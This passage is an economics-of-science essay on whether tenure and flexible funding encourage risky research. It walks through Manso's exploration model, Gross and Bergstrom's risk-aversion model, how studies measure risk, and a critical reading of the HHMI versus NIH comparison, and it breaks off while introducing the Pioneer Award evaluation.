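# Tenure, funding freedom and risky research: the evidence and what it implies for speculative alignment theory

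## Why job security and free funding might encourage risky research

Academic tenure is a permanent post at a university or research institute, which a professor keeps until retirement unless the employer can show serious cause, such as misconduct, or runs into grave financial trouble. In the United States, professors usually get tenure through the tenure track, a probationary period with a fixed end. Senior colleagues and administrators then review each candidate's record. Those who pass get tenure, and the rest have to leave. Economists call this an "up-or-out" contract, and in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count it among the most unusual employment contracts.

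The best-known defence of tenure is that it makes it hard for a university to dismiss professors for holding unpopular views. Another is that it encourages risky research. Research that could change a field will probably fail, the argument goes, and people who stand to lose a job or a laboratory after a failure will stick to work they know they can finish. Scientists make much the same argument for long grants with few conditions. The argument sounds plausible and has formal theory behind it, but the theory also shows several ways it could be wrong.

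### Who pays for research, and on what terms

A lifetime salary may be nearly all a mathematician needs to do research, but a biologist also needs staff, animals and equipment, and the money for those comes largely from grants. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe a grant as a payment in advance for research whose results nobody can fully specify in a contract. A grant maker gives up the protections that other funders have. A prize sponsor pays only after someone succeeds, the buyer in a research contract states what the researcher must deliver, and a lender can ask for the money back.

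Azoulay and Li think the bargain makes sense when a finding is worth far more to society than its discoverer could charge for it, and when nobody can specify the useful question beforehand. Their examples include a bacterium that biologists found in Yellowstone National Park in the 1960s with money from the US National Science Foundation. Its enzymes keep working across extreme temperatures, which later made possible the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way of copying DNA. Yet a politician could easily have called the project wasteful.

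Most grants are project grants, such as the R01 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the standard grant in American biomedicine (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*). A scientist proposes a project, a panel of other scientists scores the proposal, and the NIH's institutes fund applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out. In 2021 the NIH reviewed nearly 38,000 applications for grants of this kind. When a grant ends, the scientist can compete to renew it. Many applicants hold "soft money" posts, meaning they pay their own salaries out of their grants, so a failed renewal can close a laboratory and end a career.

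With person-based funding, the funder chooses a researcher based on their record and broad plans, and the researcher can then move the money from one idea to another without asking permission. The funder may also promise not to withdraw support over poor early results, which is known as failure tolerance. Tenure secures a biologist's salary but does not pay for a laboratory. Person-based funding can pay for the laboratory, but only for a fixed term, and it does not guarantee a job afterwards.

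*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses the case of Mario Capecchi to show why scientists worry about project grants. In 1980 Capecchi, at the University of Utah, applied to the NIH with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They all disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its match in the genome. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into that project anyway. By his own account, his NIH funding would have stopped abruptly if he hadn't had strong data in time. He got the data, the NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

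The story is also evidence that project grants can support risky research, since one paid for this work. But it describes a project that succeeded, and scientists who spent a grant on a long shot and lost their laboratories are unlikely to have their stories told in a Nobel lecture.

### Three things tenure may do

Tenure could affect research by selecting people, by weakening their incentives and by freeing them to explore. Tripodi and colleagues set out all three.

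Selection happens at the tenure decision, which is a hard test. If the people who pass would work hard and well under any contract, tenured professors will do better than other researchers even if tenure doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

Tenure may create what economists call moral hazard, where people no longer bear the consequences of their conduct. Professors on the tenure track have strong reasons to publish a lot, and soon. Most of that pressure ends after the tenure decision, and some professors may then work less or write minor, easy papers. Grants, prizes and the respect of colleagues still give them reasons not to, and nobody can say from theory alone which effect is stronger.

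When defenders of tenure talk about risk, they mean exploration. Projects that will probably fail become more attractive to professors once failure no longer threatens their jobs.

These effects are hard to tell apart by counting papers or citations. A professor who publishes fewer highly cited papers after tenure than before may have become lazy, or may be trying harder problems and failing more often. To distinguish the two, one has to look at the kind of work the professor took on. The usual defence of tenure also tends to overlook the years on the tenure track, when failure is punished more severely than in an ordinary job. Even if tenure encourages risk after the decision, the prospect of that decision may well discourage it beforehand. Anyone asking whether universities should keep the system would want to know the combined effect on risk-taking, including in the careers of people who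 were denied tenure.

### Manso's model: a known method and an unknown one

Researchers in this field most often cite the theory in Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011). Standard economic theory of pay is about getting people to work hard, usually by rewarding success and punishing failure. Manso asked what changes when an employer wants people to try something new.

His worker lives for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can idle, use a known method or try a new one. The known method succeeds with probability p₁, which everybody knows. The new method succeeds with probability p₂, which nobody knows, and the worker can learn about it only by trying. Manso assumes that

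E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success].

The new method initially looks worse than the known one, but a single success would make it look better than the known one. Exploitation means continuing with the known method, while exploration means trying the new one first and keeping it only if it succeeds.

Suppose the known method has a success rate of 0.5. The new method's rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the worker thinks there is a 0.38 chance that it is 0.9. A first attempt with the new method then succeeds with probability 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.404, which is lower than the known method's 0.5.

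The attempt also brings information, however. After a success, the chance that the method is good rises to about 0.85, and the probability of succeeding again with it to about 0.777. After a failure the chance that it is good falls to about 0.06, and the worker goes back to the known method. The expected number of successes from exploring is therefore

0.404 + (0.404 × 0.777) + (0.596 × 0.5) = 1.016,

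against 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 from playing safe. Exploring wins by a hair.

Manso's general condition for exploration to be worthwhile is

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂ | success] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂ | success] − p₁).

The fraction on the right is the most the worker should give up in the first period in return for the information. In the example, it is 0.109. The worker actually gives up 0.5 − 0.404 = 0.096, which is slightly less.

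Now suppose a failure in the first period ends the contract. A worker who explores can expect 0.404 + 0.314 = 0.718 successes, because they can no longer fall back on the known method after a failure. A worker who uses the known method from the start can expect 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A worker paid a fixed sum per success will now choose the known method, although nothing about either method has changed.

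The size of this effect deserves some attention. With a secure job, exploring pays as long as the chance that the new method is good exceeds about 0.367. With dismissal after a failure, the chance has to exceed 0.40. The 0.38 in the example lies in that narrow band by design, and a worker who was slightly more hopeful would explore under either rule. Extending the same example to three periods changes the picture again:

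| Terms of employment | Expected successes, playing safe | Expected successes, exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods, secure job | 1.000 | 1.016 |
| Two periods, first failure ends the job | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Three periods, secure job | 1.500 | 1.637 |
| Three periods, first failure ends the job | 0.875 | 0.996 |

With a secure job, adding a third period raises the gain from exploring from 0.016 to 0.137, because a worker who has found a better method can use it for longer. Manso makes this point in general terms. The last row complicates the case for job security. Exploring comes out ahead even when the first failure ends the job, because someone who finds a method that works nine times in ten is also less likely to lose the post later. Whether the threat of dismissal discourages exploration therefore depends on how long the job could last and how good the new method might turn out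 to be.

### The contract that gets people to explore

So far the worker has cared only about successes. Manso then adds an employer who sets the worker's pay. Working takes effort and idling takes none, but the employer sees only successes and failures, so pay can depend only on those.

If the employer wants the worker to use the known method, the best contract looks like ordinary performance pay, with a reward for success in each period. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing extra for a success in the first period, because the known method is more likely to produce one and a reward would steer the worker towards it. Instead, it pays well for two successes in a row. If the worker fails in the first period, it still pays enough for a success in the second to keep the worker from idling. That payment is c₁/(p₁ − p₀), where c₁ is the effort that the known method takes,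 p₁ is its probability of success, and p₀ is the probability of success when idling.

In some cases the employer should even pay for early failure, namely when the worker is tempted by the safe method and a failure is better evidence of exploring than two successes would be. In the invented example, an explorer fails in the first period with probability 0.596 and a worker using the known method with probability 0.5, a ratio of 1.19. The explorer succeeds twice in a row with probability 0.314 and the other worker with probability 0.25, a ratio of 1.26. Two successes are therefore stronger evidence of exploring, so the employer would reward those instead. If the new method is less likely to work, the comparison can reverse, and Manso's contract may then pay more to someone who fails twice than to someone who succeeds early and fails late.

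The employer also has to commit to pay over the long term. Manso shows that a series of short contracts motivates use of the known method as well as one long contract does. Short contracts make exploration more expensive to motivate, and they cannot motivate it at all when the new method takes enough extra effort. An employer who settles pay after every period can reward early success, which favours the known method, or early failure, which favours idling. Only later results can distinguish a worker who explored from one who used the known method or idled.

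In Manso's model, the effect of threatening dismissal depends on whether the worker is mainly tempted to idle or to play safe. The threat helps the employer get exploration for less money when the main temptation is to idle. When it is to play safe, the threat does harm, and the employer may do best by promising to keep a worker it would later prefer to dismiss, which is the closest thing in the model to tenure.

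The worker also needs feedback. Exploration has value only because the worker can change course after learning how the first attempt went, so security and patience do not help someone who cannot find out whether an idea is working. In the invented example, a worker without feedback has to fix both choices in advance. Using the new method twice then yields 0.808 expected successes, and trying it once before going back to the known method yields 0.904, both well below the 1.00 from using the known method both times.

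Some laboratory evidence supports the core prediction. In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) gave people a task that involved running a business under different pay schemes. People who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more, and were more likely to discover a new strategy, than people on a fixed wage or standard performance pay. The fixed-wage result is relevant to tenure because a fixed wage also protects people who fail, but it doesn't reward later success.

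Manso offers tenure as an example of his theory, and adds that universities usually protect researchers from dismissal for some years even before granting it. The fit seems loose to me. Real tenure tracks reward early success and end in dismissal after early failure, which is close to the contract Manso would recommend for exploitation. After tenure, failure is tolerated but late success brings few formal rewards, so any reward has to come from prizes, grants and reputation. Long-term support for a person is a closer match, which is why Azoulay and colleagues chose Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators to test the theory.

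Two of the model's simplifications matter for science. First, every success is the same size. Manso concedes that if a new method could produce one very large success early on, the best contract might reward that success directly. Second, the model assumes that the employer wants exploration. It shows how to encourage more exploration, but not whether a field has too little.

### When failure looks like idleness

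Scientists advance by what they publish. Their CVs list papers but not the hours they worked or the bold projects that failed, so a colleague at another university who sees a gap in the list cannot tell whether the scientist tried something risky that failed or did very little. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) examines this problem, which becomes acute when nobody can wait for later results.

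In the model, each researcher does one study and chooses a level of effort, e, and a level of risk, r, both between 0 and 1. Effort is a burden to the researcher, but risk in itself is not. A riskier study is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but any result it does produce is more valuable on average. The scientific community sees only the value of the result and shares out money, jobs and prestige accordingly. The public provides more of these when science as a whole produces more. Researchers, like most people, dislike having their livelihoods depend on luck.

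If the community could see effort, it would pay everyone who put in the agreed amount the same, whatever the study's result. Researchers would then have no reason to avoid risk and would choose the level that is best for science, even if the community couldn't see how much risk they took. But if effort is hidden too, equal pay encourages people to do nothing. The community therefore has to pay more for a publication than for a failure, which penalises researchers who take risks. It could offset that penalty by paying very large rewards for the greatest discoveries, but incomes would then depend heavily on luck, and researchers would rather have flatter rewards and do safer work.

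Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example in which a study with effort e and risk r yields a publication with probability e(1 − r). A publication has an average value of r, so average output is e × r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and a risk of one half. Effort reduces the researcher's well-being by 0.1e², and a reward w raises it by √w. Under the scale of rewards that researchers prefer, output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum. A planner who put output first could reach 0.25 while observing no more than the community does, but the researchers would be worse off. If effort and risk were both visible, output would be 0.25 and the researchers would be better off than in either case.

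Gross and Bergstrom prove their general claim, that scientists take less risk than would be most productive, only for the case where effort affects the chance of getting a publication but not how good it is. When effort affects both, they have a second numerical example with the same result and an argument for expecting it more widely. They acknowledge that they have no proof for this case, but they have not found a counterexample. The model assumes that all scientists are alike and that each does a single study, whereas real scientists can mix safe projects with risky ones and can often rescue something publishable from a failed one. It also assumes that effort is hidden, which is a poor description of a huge physics collaboration, where colleagues can see who is working.

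A guaranteed salary removes the penalty for a failed gamble, but in Gross and Bergstrom's model it would also remove the reason to work. Universities could avoid this problem if the tenure track had already selected people who work hard without being made to. The model cannot represent that selection because its scientists are all alike, but it suggests that tenure can free people to explore only if it has first selected the right ones. Judging scientists over a longer period is another way to avoid the problem. In Manso's model, the employer can forgive an early failure because someone who idles is unlikely to succeed later. The community in Gross and Bergstrom's model judges only one study, so it has no later results to consider.

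Gross and Bergstrom's account also explains why funders announce programmes for risky research but then ask applicants to list what their last grant produced. They think this may be a reasonable compromise for people who can check only outputs. Scientists may complain that their field is too cautious and still prefer the rewards that cause the caution.

### How studies measure risk

Nobody can observe how likely a project was to fail when it began. Azoulay and Greenblatt take risk in science to mean uncertainty about whether a project will succeed at all, and they point out that a project can fail because the hypothesis is wrong, the team can't carry out the experiment, a rival gets there first, or colleagues reject a sound result. The race to make human insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s carried little risk that the hypothesis was wrong, because others had already worked out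 the basic technique, but the work was hard to carry out and competition was fierce. Ignaz Semmelweis took almost no technical risk when he urged doctors to wash their hands, but he put his career at great risk.

Most studies infer risk from publications, and many start with citations. If researchers take bigger risks, they should have more great successes and more failures. A common measure is the number of hit papers, which are those near the top of the citation ranking for their field and year. Tripodi and colleagues use the top 5 per cent. Studies need to compare papers of the same age because older ones have had longer to collect citations. According to Azoulay and colleagues, a life sciences paper from 1980 needed at least 98 citations to reach the top 5 per cent, while one from 2000 needed 57.

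More hits alone are weak evidence of risk-taking, since better or better-funded scientists also produce more of them. An increase in both hits and failures is stronger evidence. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also count flops, papers that do worse than anything the same scientist had published before. Azoulay and Greenblatt use the gap between the best and worst citation rankings among a single grant's papers. That gap tends to widen as the number of papers grows, even when no project is riskier, so a fair comparison has to account for output. A more serious problem is that both measures miss unpublished failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that a truly failed project is more likely to go unpublished than to appear in a minor journal. An uncited paper may also come from a safe, dull project rather than a risky one that failed.

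A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on, and as consolidating if they cite both. The measure picks up papers that displaced earlier work, so it misses failed attempts to overturn a theory, however daring. It also depends on citation habits, which differ between fields and change over time.

Change of topic is a more direct sign of exploration because it does not depend on success. Tripodi and colleagues link two papers by the same author if they share references, use an algorithm to sort the linked papers into clusters, and treat each cluster as a topic. A cluster that appears only after tenure is a new topic. Azoulay and Greenblatt use the subject keywords that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine assign to biomedical papers. They define pivoting as the share of keyword pairs in a grant's papers that are new compared with the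 scientist's previous five years, and standing out as the share that appear in no other funded researcher's proposal in the same area. But the pivoting measure can rank risk wrongly. A scientist who moves into a crowded, fashionable field where results come easily would seem to take more risk than one who spends twenty years on a single problem that everybody expects them to fail to solve.

Novelty scores measure how unusual a paper is for science as a whole, not whether it is correct. Tripodi and colleagues take each pair of sources in a paper's reference list and compare how often the pair occurs in the literature with how often it would occur by chance. They count a paper as novel if at least a tenth or so of its pairs occur less often than chance would predict. This method works well when a chemist borrows from geology, but it is likely to miss a mathematician's startling argument if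 the paper cites the usual sources.

Azoulay and Greenblatt warn against treating novelty as a substitute for risk. One of their examples is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim in the early 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly simple to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. A project can also be very valuable without being very risky. By the time the Human Genome Project began, earlier advances in sequencing had made success likely. Risk, novelty and quality often go together in famous discoveries, which is probably why people confuse them, but a policy could easily increase one without the others. For example, a rise in novelty with no rise in failures would be poor evidence that researchers were taking more risks.

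### Selection, treatment and comparison groups

Even a perfect measure of risk would not show that tenure or free funding causes researchers to take risks. Funders and universities choose people carefully, and the people they choose differ from the rest. Differences due to who gets the support are selection effects, while differences that the support itself produces are treatment effects. A university may value a system that only picks good people, but the claim that security frees researchers to take risks is about a treatment effect.

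Comparing the same people before and after tenure helps, but they grow older and busier, and their fields change. Tenure decisions also introduce regression to the mean, which would make tenure look harmful even if it had no effect. If two hundred assistant professors had equal ability and differed only in luck, and a committee promoted the hundred with the most hit papers, that group's luck would be average over the next five years. Their hit rate would fall even though they worked just as hard and took no more risks.

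Difference-in-differences is a common way to separate a grant's effect from changes that affect everybody. Suppose that scientists who win a flexible grant go from four hit papers in the five years before it to seven in the five years after, while similar scientists without the grant go from three to five. The winners gained three and the others gained two, so the estimated effect of the grant is one extra hit paper. Comparing the gains removes permanent differences between the groups and whatever raised output for everyone. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. That is doubtful when the selection committee is good, because it looks for people whose best work is about to appear. Researchers try to reduce the problem by giving more weight to unfunded scientists whose earlier records resemble those of the winners, but they can match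 people only on what the records contain.

Random assignment would give clearer evidence of whether job security and free funding encourage risky research. Tripodi and colleagues note how hard it is to run an experiment on tenure, or even to find a natural experiment. Grants are easier to randomise, and Azoulay and Li urge funders to start doing so.

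## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

The best-known test of these ideas on working scientists is a study by Azoulay and colleagues (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2011). They compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar biologists who depended on the NIH, and estimate that HHMI's support nearly doubled the number of papers its scientists got into the top 1 per cent by citations. The scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of that increase may have other causes. This matters because people who want funders to choose scientists rather than projects often cite the study.

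HHMI is a private non-profit organisation that was spending almost $700 million a year at the time. Its investigators stay at their own universities, where they typically lead groups of 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. HHMI considered only scientists who already had tenure or were on the tenure track at a major university, medical centre or research institute. The study therefore tests the effect of giving money with few conditions to researchers who already have academic posts. It cannot show the effect of tenure, or of such funding on people without an academic post.

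### Two ways of paying for a laboratory

The two funders offered quite different terms.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Length of support | Usually three to five years | Three, five or seven years, depending on academic rank |
| What the funder chooses | A project | A scientist |
| Renewal application | Detailed plans and a full record of achievements | Five papers and a short plan, then an oral defence |
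| Time to review | At least three months | About six weeks |
| Feedback | A written critique of varying quality | Advice from eminent reviewers and yearly meetings with other investigators |
| If the funder says no | The money stops | Two more years of support |

HHMI investigators published 29 papers on average in the five years after their appointment, so the limit of five papers let a typical investigator leave out most of them, along with every experiment that led nowhere. The two-year phase-down gave investigators who lost HHMI's support time to find other funding before they had to close their laboratories. Those with tenure also kept their university posts, so HHMI's terms were not their only protection.

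The difference in length is smaller than it appears in the study. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical R01 as lasting three years, based on grants that began between the 1970s and the early 2000s. According to a critique of the study on the blog Nintil, fewer than one in ten R01s now run for three years or less, and such short grants were already uncommon by 2011. About 70 per cent of the HHMI scientists in the study had initial terms of five years, which is no longer than many project grants.

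Freedom to change direction could matter even when the terms are equally long. In an appendix, Azoulay and colleagues extend Manso's model to show why. A scientist with a project grant has to stay with one method for two periods, whatever happens in the first. The new method starts with worse odds than the known one, so the scientist would choose it only out of a liking for the work, never for its expected results. A scientist with person-based funding can try the new method and go back to the known one after a failure, so the new method is worth trying if it is promising enough. The model exaggerates the contrast, since NIH grantees can depart from their plans to some extent, as Capecchi did.

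HHMI urges its investigators to take risks, but it could still punish those who fail, so Azoulay and colleagues looked at whom it reappointed. HHMI ended its support for 11 of 71 investigators (15.5 per cent) at the first review and 17 of the remaining 60 (28.3 per cent) at the second. Investigators who had published more, or had more highly cited papers, were no more likely to pass the first review, but they were more likely to pass the second. At that review, each extra paper in the previous term was associated with an increase of 2.4 percentage points in the chance of reappointment, and each extra paper in the top 1 per cent by citations with an increase of 5.3 points.

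This fits what HHMI's administrators and investigators told the researchers, who heard that the first review was lenient and looked mainly for new projects with uncertain prospects. It is good evidence that the contract tolerated early failure in practice. A count of all papers predicts the second decision better than a count of top papers does, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit) of 0.34 against 0.19. Azoulay and colleagues nevertheless infer that reviewers cared more about work that transforms a field than about the length of a CV, because the figure for top papers is twice as large. That doesn't follow, because top papers are much rarer, so one more of them marks a bigger difference between two scientists.

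About four in ten of these HHMI investigators lost their support at one of the first two reviews. An investigator on five-year terms had roughly ten years before a review that depended on results, which is a long time to pursue a risky idea but much less than a permanent job allows.

### Finding comparable scientists

The study covers 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 or 1995, leaving out three who later withdrew by choice. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the runners-up, who would have been the obvious comparison group. HHMI's reviewers also gave candidates letter grades instead of continuous scores, which ruled out comparing those just above and just below the cut-off.

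Instead, the researchers used 393 winners of early-career prizes from five charities: Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen. These prizes go to promising life scientists within two years of setting up their own laboratories. Like HHMI, the charities ask senior scientists to judge the person rather than a single project. Each prize is a one-time grant worth about a third of a typical R01. A Pew scholar, for example, got $60,000 a year for four years. Prize winners therefore still had to compete for NIH grants to keep their laboratories going.

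The prize winners were excellent scientists, but the HHMI group was already stronger before appointment. Both groups had finished their degrees in about the same year. By the time of appointment, the average HHMI scientist had published 33 papers, 8.5 of them in the top 1 per cent by citations. The average prize winner had published 25, with 3.7 in the top 1 per cent. HHMI scientists had also received more NIH money, about $1.5 million compared with $1.1 million.

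To make the groups more alike, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability of HHMI appointment from factors such as sex, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers published as head of a laboratory. They then dropped four HHMI scientists whose records were too strong for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment, mostly because they hadn't produced a high-impact paper since starting their own laboratories. That left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

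Their preferred method weights each remaining prize winner by p/(1 − p), where p is that scientist's estimated probability of appointment. A prize winner with a 40 per cent probability gets a weight of 0.67, and one with a 5 per cent probability gets 0.05. Giving more weight to likelier appointees makes the prize winners as a group resemble the HHMI group more closely. The researchers then apply these weights to a difference-in-differences comparison, which also removes fixed differences between the groups.

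### More papers, more hits and more flops

The table shows the estimated effect of HHMI's support on the number of papers at each citation level, as percentages converted from the coefficients Azoulay and colleagues report. The simple comparison adjusts for age, sex, degree and type of laboratory but not for how HHMI chose people.

| Papers | Simple comparison | Plain difference-in-differences | Weighted difference-in-differences (preferred) |
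|---|---|---|---|
| All | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25 per cent | +67% | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5 per cent | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1 per cent | +162% | +44% | +97% |

The effect is largest for the most highly cited papers under every method. Its size is much less certain because there are so few HHMI scientists. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 97 per cent figure runs from about 23 to 215 per cent.

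The unweighted estimate for top papers is less than half the weighted one. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the weighted estimate because the two groups may have been following different trends before the HHMI appointments. HHMI scientists also had unusually high output just before their appointment. If part of that was a temporary peak, a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the effect of HHMI's support.

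The two methods also cover different years. The plain estimates use every year. According to an appendix, the preferred estimates compare 1986–94 with 1998–2006, which leaves out the first few years after appointment. The two groups published at much the same rate during those first years, so excluding that period will tend to make the effect look larger. The 97 per cent figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the difference after HHMI's support had time to take effect than as the average gain from the day of appointment.

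Higher output alone doesn't explain the increase in top papers. If output rose by 39 per cent and its quality stayed the same, the number of top papers would also rise by 39 per cent. On the preferred estimate, that number rose by 97 per cent, so the share of papers reaching the top 1 per cent must have risen by about 40 per cent. On the plain estimate, the share rose by about 20 per cent.

Azoulay and colleagues also counted flops, the papers that ranked below the same scientist's weakest earlier one, so a flop may be an ordinary paper. For example, the weakest earlier paper by Iva Greenwald of Columbia University, from 1993, had 11 citations, which put it at the 52nd percentile for its year. After HHMI appointed her, she published three flops, at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles, and three papers that ranked above her best earlier one.

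The researchers report that HHMI scientists had 35 per cent more flops than prize winners, though their coefficients imply 31 to 41 per cent, depending on the weights. Before any adjustment, the averages are almost identical, at 3.48 flops for HHMI scientists and 3.45 for prize winners. The researchers regard the higher number of flops as some of their best evidence that HHMI encouraged risk, since a funder that only picked talented people should not get more failures.

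But people who publish more papers will normally publish more weak ones too. Allowing for how HHMI chose people, the estimated rise was 31 or 37 per cent in flops and about 25 per cent in all papers. Flops per paper therefore rose by between 4 and 9 per cent, which is far too little to distinguish from no change in a sample of this size. Another count, of papers in the bottom quarter by citations, gave no clear result. Neither count includes unpublished failures. The study provides good evidence that HHMI scientists had more successes, but only weak evidence that they failed at a higher rate.

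Azoulay and colleagues measured whether scientists changed topic by checking what share of the subject keywords on each scientist's later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones. They estimated that this overlap was about 10 per cent lower for HHMI scientists than for prize winners after adjustment. The raw averages were 8.5 per cent for HHMI scientists and 10.4 per cent for prize winners, so both groups had changed most of their keywords. A wider range of journals also cited the HHMI scientists' work.

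HHMI scientists also used slightly newer keywords. Their keywords were about 2.7 per cent younger, or about seven months, since the average keyword was about 23 years old. Nintil's author dismisses the effect as 0.027 years, but that coefficient is a proportion. Seven months is still a small difference, and the plain difference-in-differences estimate is not statistically significant.

The timing fits Manso's theory fairly well. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment. The prize winners had slightly more papers in the top 5 per cent for a while, but the gap was well within what chance could produce. HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four to five years. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this delay. Some had waited until their first renewal before trying anything very different. Others were eager to start at once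 on a new disease, a new animal or a new discipline. One group said their existing projects had gradually opened up opportunities that HHMI's support let them take.

Between 2003 and 2008, HHMI scientists also applied for fewer NIH R01 grants than prize winners did, an average of 3.2 against 5.1. NIH reviewers gave their applications poorer scores, averaging 178 against 162 on a scale where 100 is best. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that reviewers disliked work that was more exploratory, but they acknowledge that people who already have HHMI money may put less effort into their applications.

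### How much did HHMI's support cause?

The most serious doubt is about selection. Azoulay and colleagues admit that HHMI's reviewers might recognise people who are about to branch out before their papers show any sign of it. They think this unlikely because the prize committees used similar judges and the two groups' earlier papers had similarly new keywords and similarly broad readerships.

The comparison with the prize committees is not very reassuring, because HHMI's reviewers had much better information, even if they were no more skilled. The prize committees chose people at the very start of their independent careers, when it is hard to tell a young scientist's ideas from a former supervisor's. HHMI's reviewers usually chose years later, often around the time of the tenure decision, and could see what candidates had done on their own.

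Nintil's critique suggests that this explains much of the result, because of regression to the mean. The weights favour prize winners who looked most like HHMI scientists on paper, and some of them may have had a lucky run. The critique cites a decline in the weighted prize winners' top papers, which the study does not explain. HHMI's reviewers had read the candidates' work and looked closely at their plans, so they may have been better at avoiding scientists who had just been lucky.

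The delay before the groups separated counts somewhat against this explanation, because lucky scientists should start to do worse soon after their luck runs out. But biology papers can appear years after their experiments began, so papers from the first two or three years would partly reflect earlier work in both groups. The delay would also be expected if HHMI's money paid for bigger laboratories that took time to build.

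Nintil also notes that the researchers' model of HHMI's choices explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in who got an appointment. That low figure does not prove bias. If chance decided the rest, the study would be similar to a randomised experiment. The comparison would be biased if reviewers relied on real signs of promise that the model missed, which seems much more likely given how carefully HHMI chooses.

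On these grounds, the critique prefers the plain estimate for top papers, which is a little over 40 per cent. It claims the researchers admit that the weighted figure is more open to bias from earlier trends, when in fact they argue the opposite. The plain estimate could also be too high. If HHMI chose people who were going to pull ahead anyway, both methods would count the results of their talent as HHMI's effect, and the true effect could be smaller than either figure. Overall, the critique seems right to conclude that the data are compatible with a very large effect, but are much stronger evidence that HHMI can find exceptional scientists than that it makes them exceptional.

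Self-selection by scientists is a lesser worry. At the time, each university could nominate only a few candidates for HHMI, so scientists who preferred exploratory work could not simply put themselves forward. Universities may well have known what HHMI favored, though, and chosen accordingly. HHMI now lets scientists apply for themselves, which would make self-selection a bigger problem in a study of more recent investigators.

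Even if the effect is real, it could come from money rather than from freedom or patience. HHMI gave its investigators research budgets that Nintil's author puts at roughly $1 million a year, while the average R01 in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, because extra money cannot buy proportionally more good ideas. They also note an earlier finding by the economists Jacob and Lefgren that R01 money had little effect on citations, though they hesitate to apply it to scientists as accomplished as these.

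The change in topics is harder to attribute to money because the researchers measured overlap as a share of keywords, not a total. But a larger laboratory can run more kinds of experiment at once, and a scientist with a generous budget can afford equipment for a new field. Separating the effects of money and freedom would require comparing scientists who have equal budgets but different funding conditions.

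HHMI's prestige could also have increased citations without any change in the work. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested this using papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. The appointment could not have changed those papers, so any extra citations compared with a matched sample must have come from the author's new status. They found a small increase that soon disappeared. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain or the scientist had been relatively unknown.

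Prestige is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain in hit papers, but it may explain some of it. According to MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Azoulay said the increase was greatest for recent papers, papers in new areas of research and papers in less prominent journals. If prestige helps most in new areas, it would tend to inflate citations of the exploratory work that HHMI wants to encourage. The test also covers only older papers, so it cannot show how much HHMI's name helped a scientist get new papers into leading journals.

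HHMI's name and money may also have attracted better students. The 73 HHMI scientists trained 83 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, an average of more than one per scientist. The 393 prize winners they were compared with trained 90, fewer than one for every four scientists. Azoulay and colleagues think it plausible that talented young researchers drawn to exploration sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, HHMI's support led to better papers partly by moving good people between laboratories. A funder that gave every laboratory HHMI's terms could not reproduce that part of the gain, because there would be no other laboratories to draw the best students from.

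Even a perfect comparison would not show which part of HHMI's contract mattered, because its scientists got more money, freedom to change direction, a lenient first review, funding that tapered off if they weren't renewed, and expert advice all at once. A funder who copied only the freedom might get nearly all of the benefit or much less.

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that HHMI's approach would work on a much larger scale. HHMI chooses only people with exceptional promise, and others might respond differently to the same freedom. Its detailed reviews take up a lot of eminent scientists' time, and the advice could get worse if many more people needed it. The NIH also has to spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, which is easier when it can point to the merits of a project rather than a person. For these reasons, they say readers should not take their results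 as a criticism of the NIH.

### The Pioneer Award and MIRA

The NIH has also tried person-based funding. Its Director's Pioneer Award gives a small number of scientists up to five years of support, which Nintil puts at about $700,000 a year. Unlike a Pioneer Award, HHMI's support is renewable, pays for the laboratory as a whole and does not require a new direction of research, according to an NIH briefing.

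The NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute to evaluate the award. The evaluators compared all 35 scientists who won it from 2004 to 2006 with four groups: matched R01 holders, random sets of R01 grants with the same total cost, 39 HHMI investigators from 2005, and finalists who did not win. The finalists were a valuable addition because the HHMI study had no comparable group. The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers, so they did not have to rely on citations alone.

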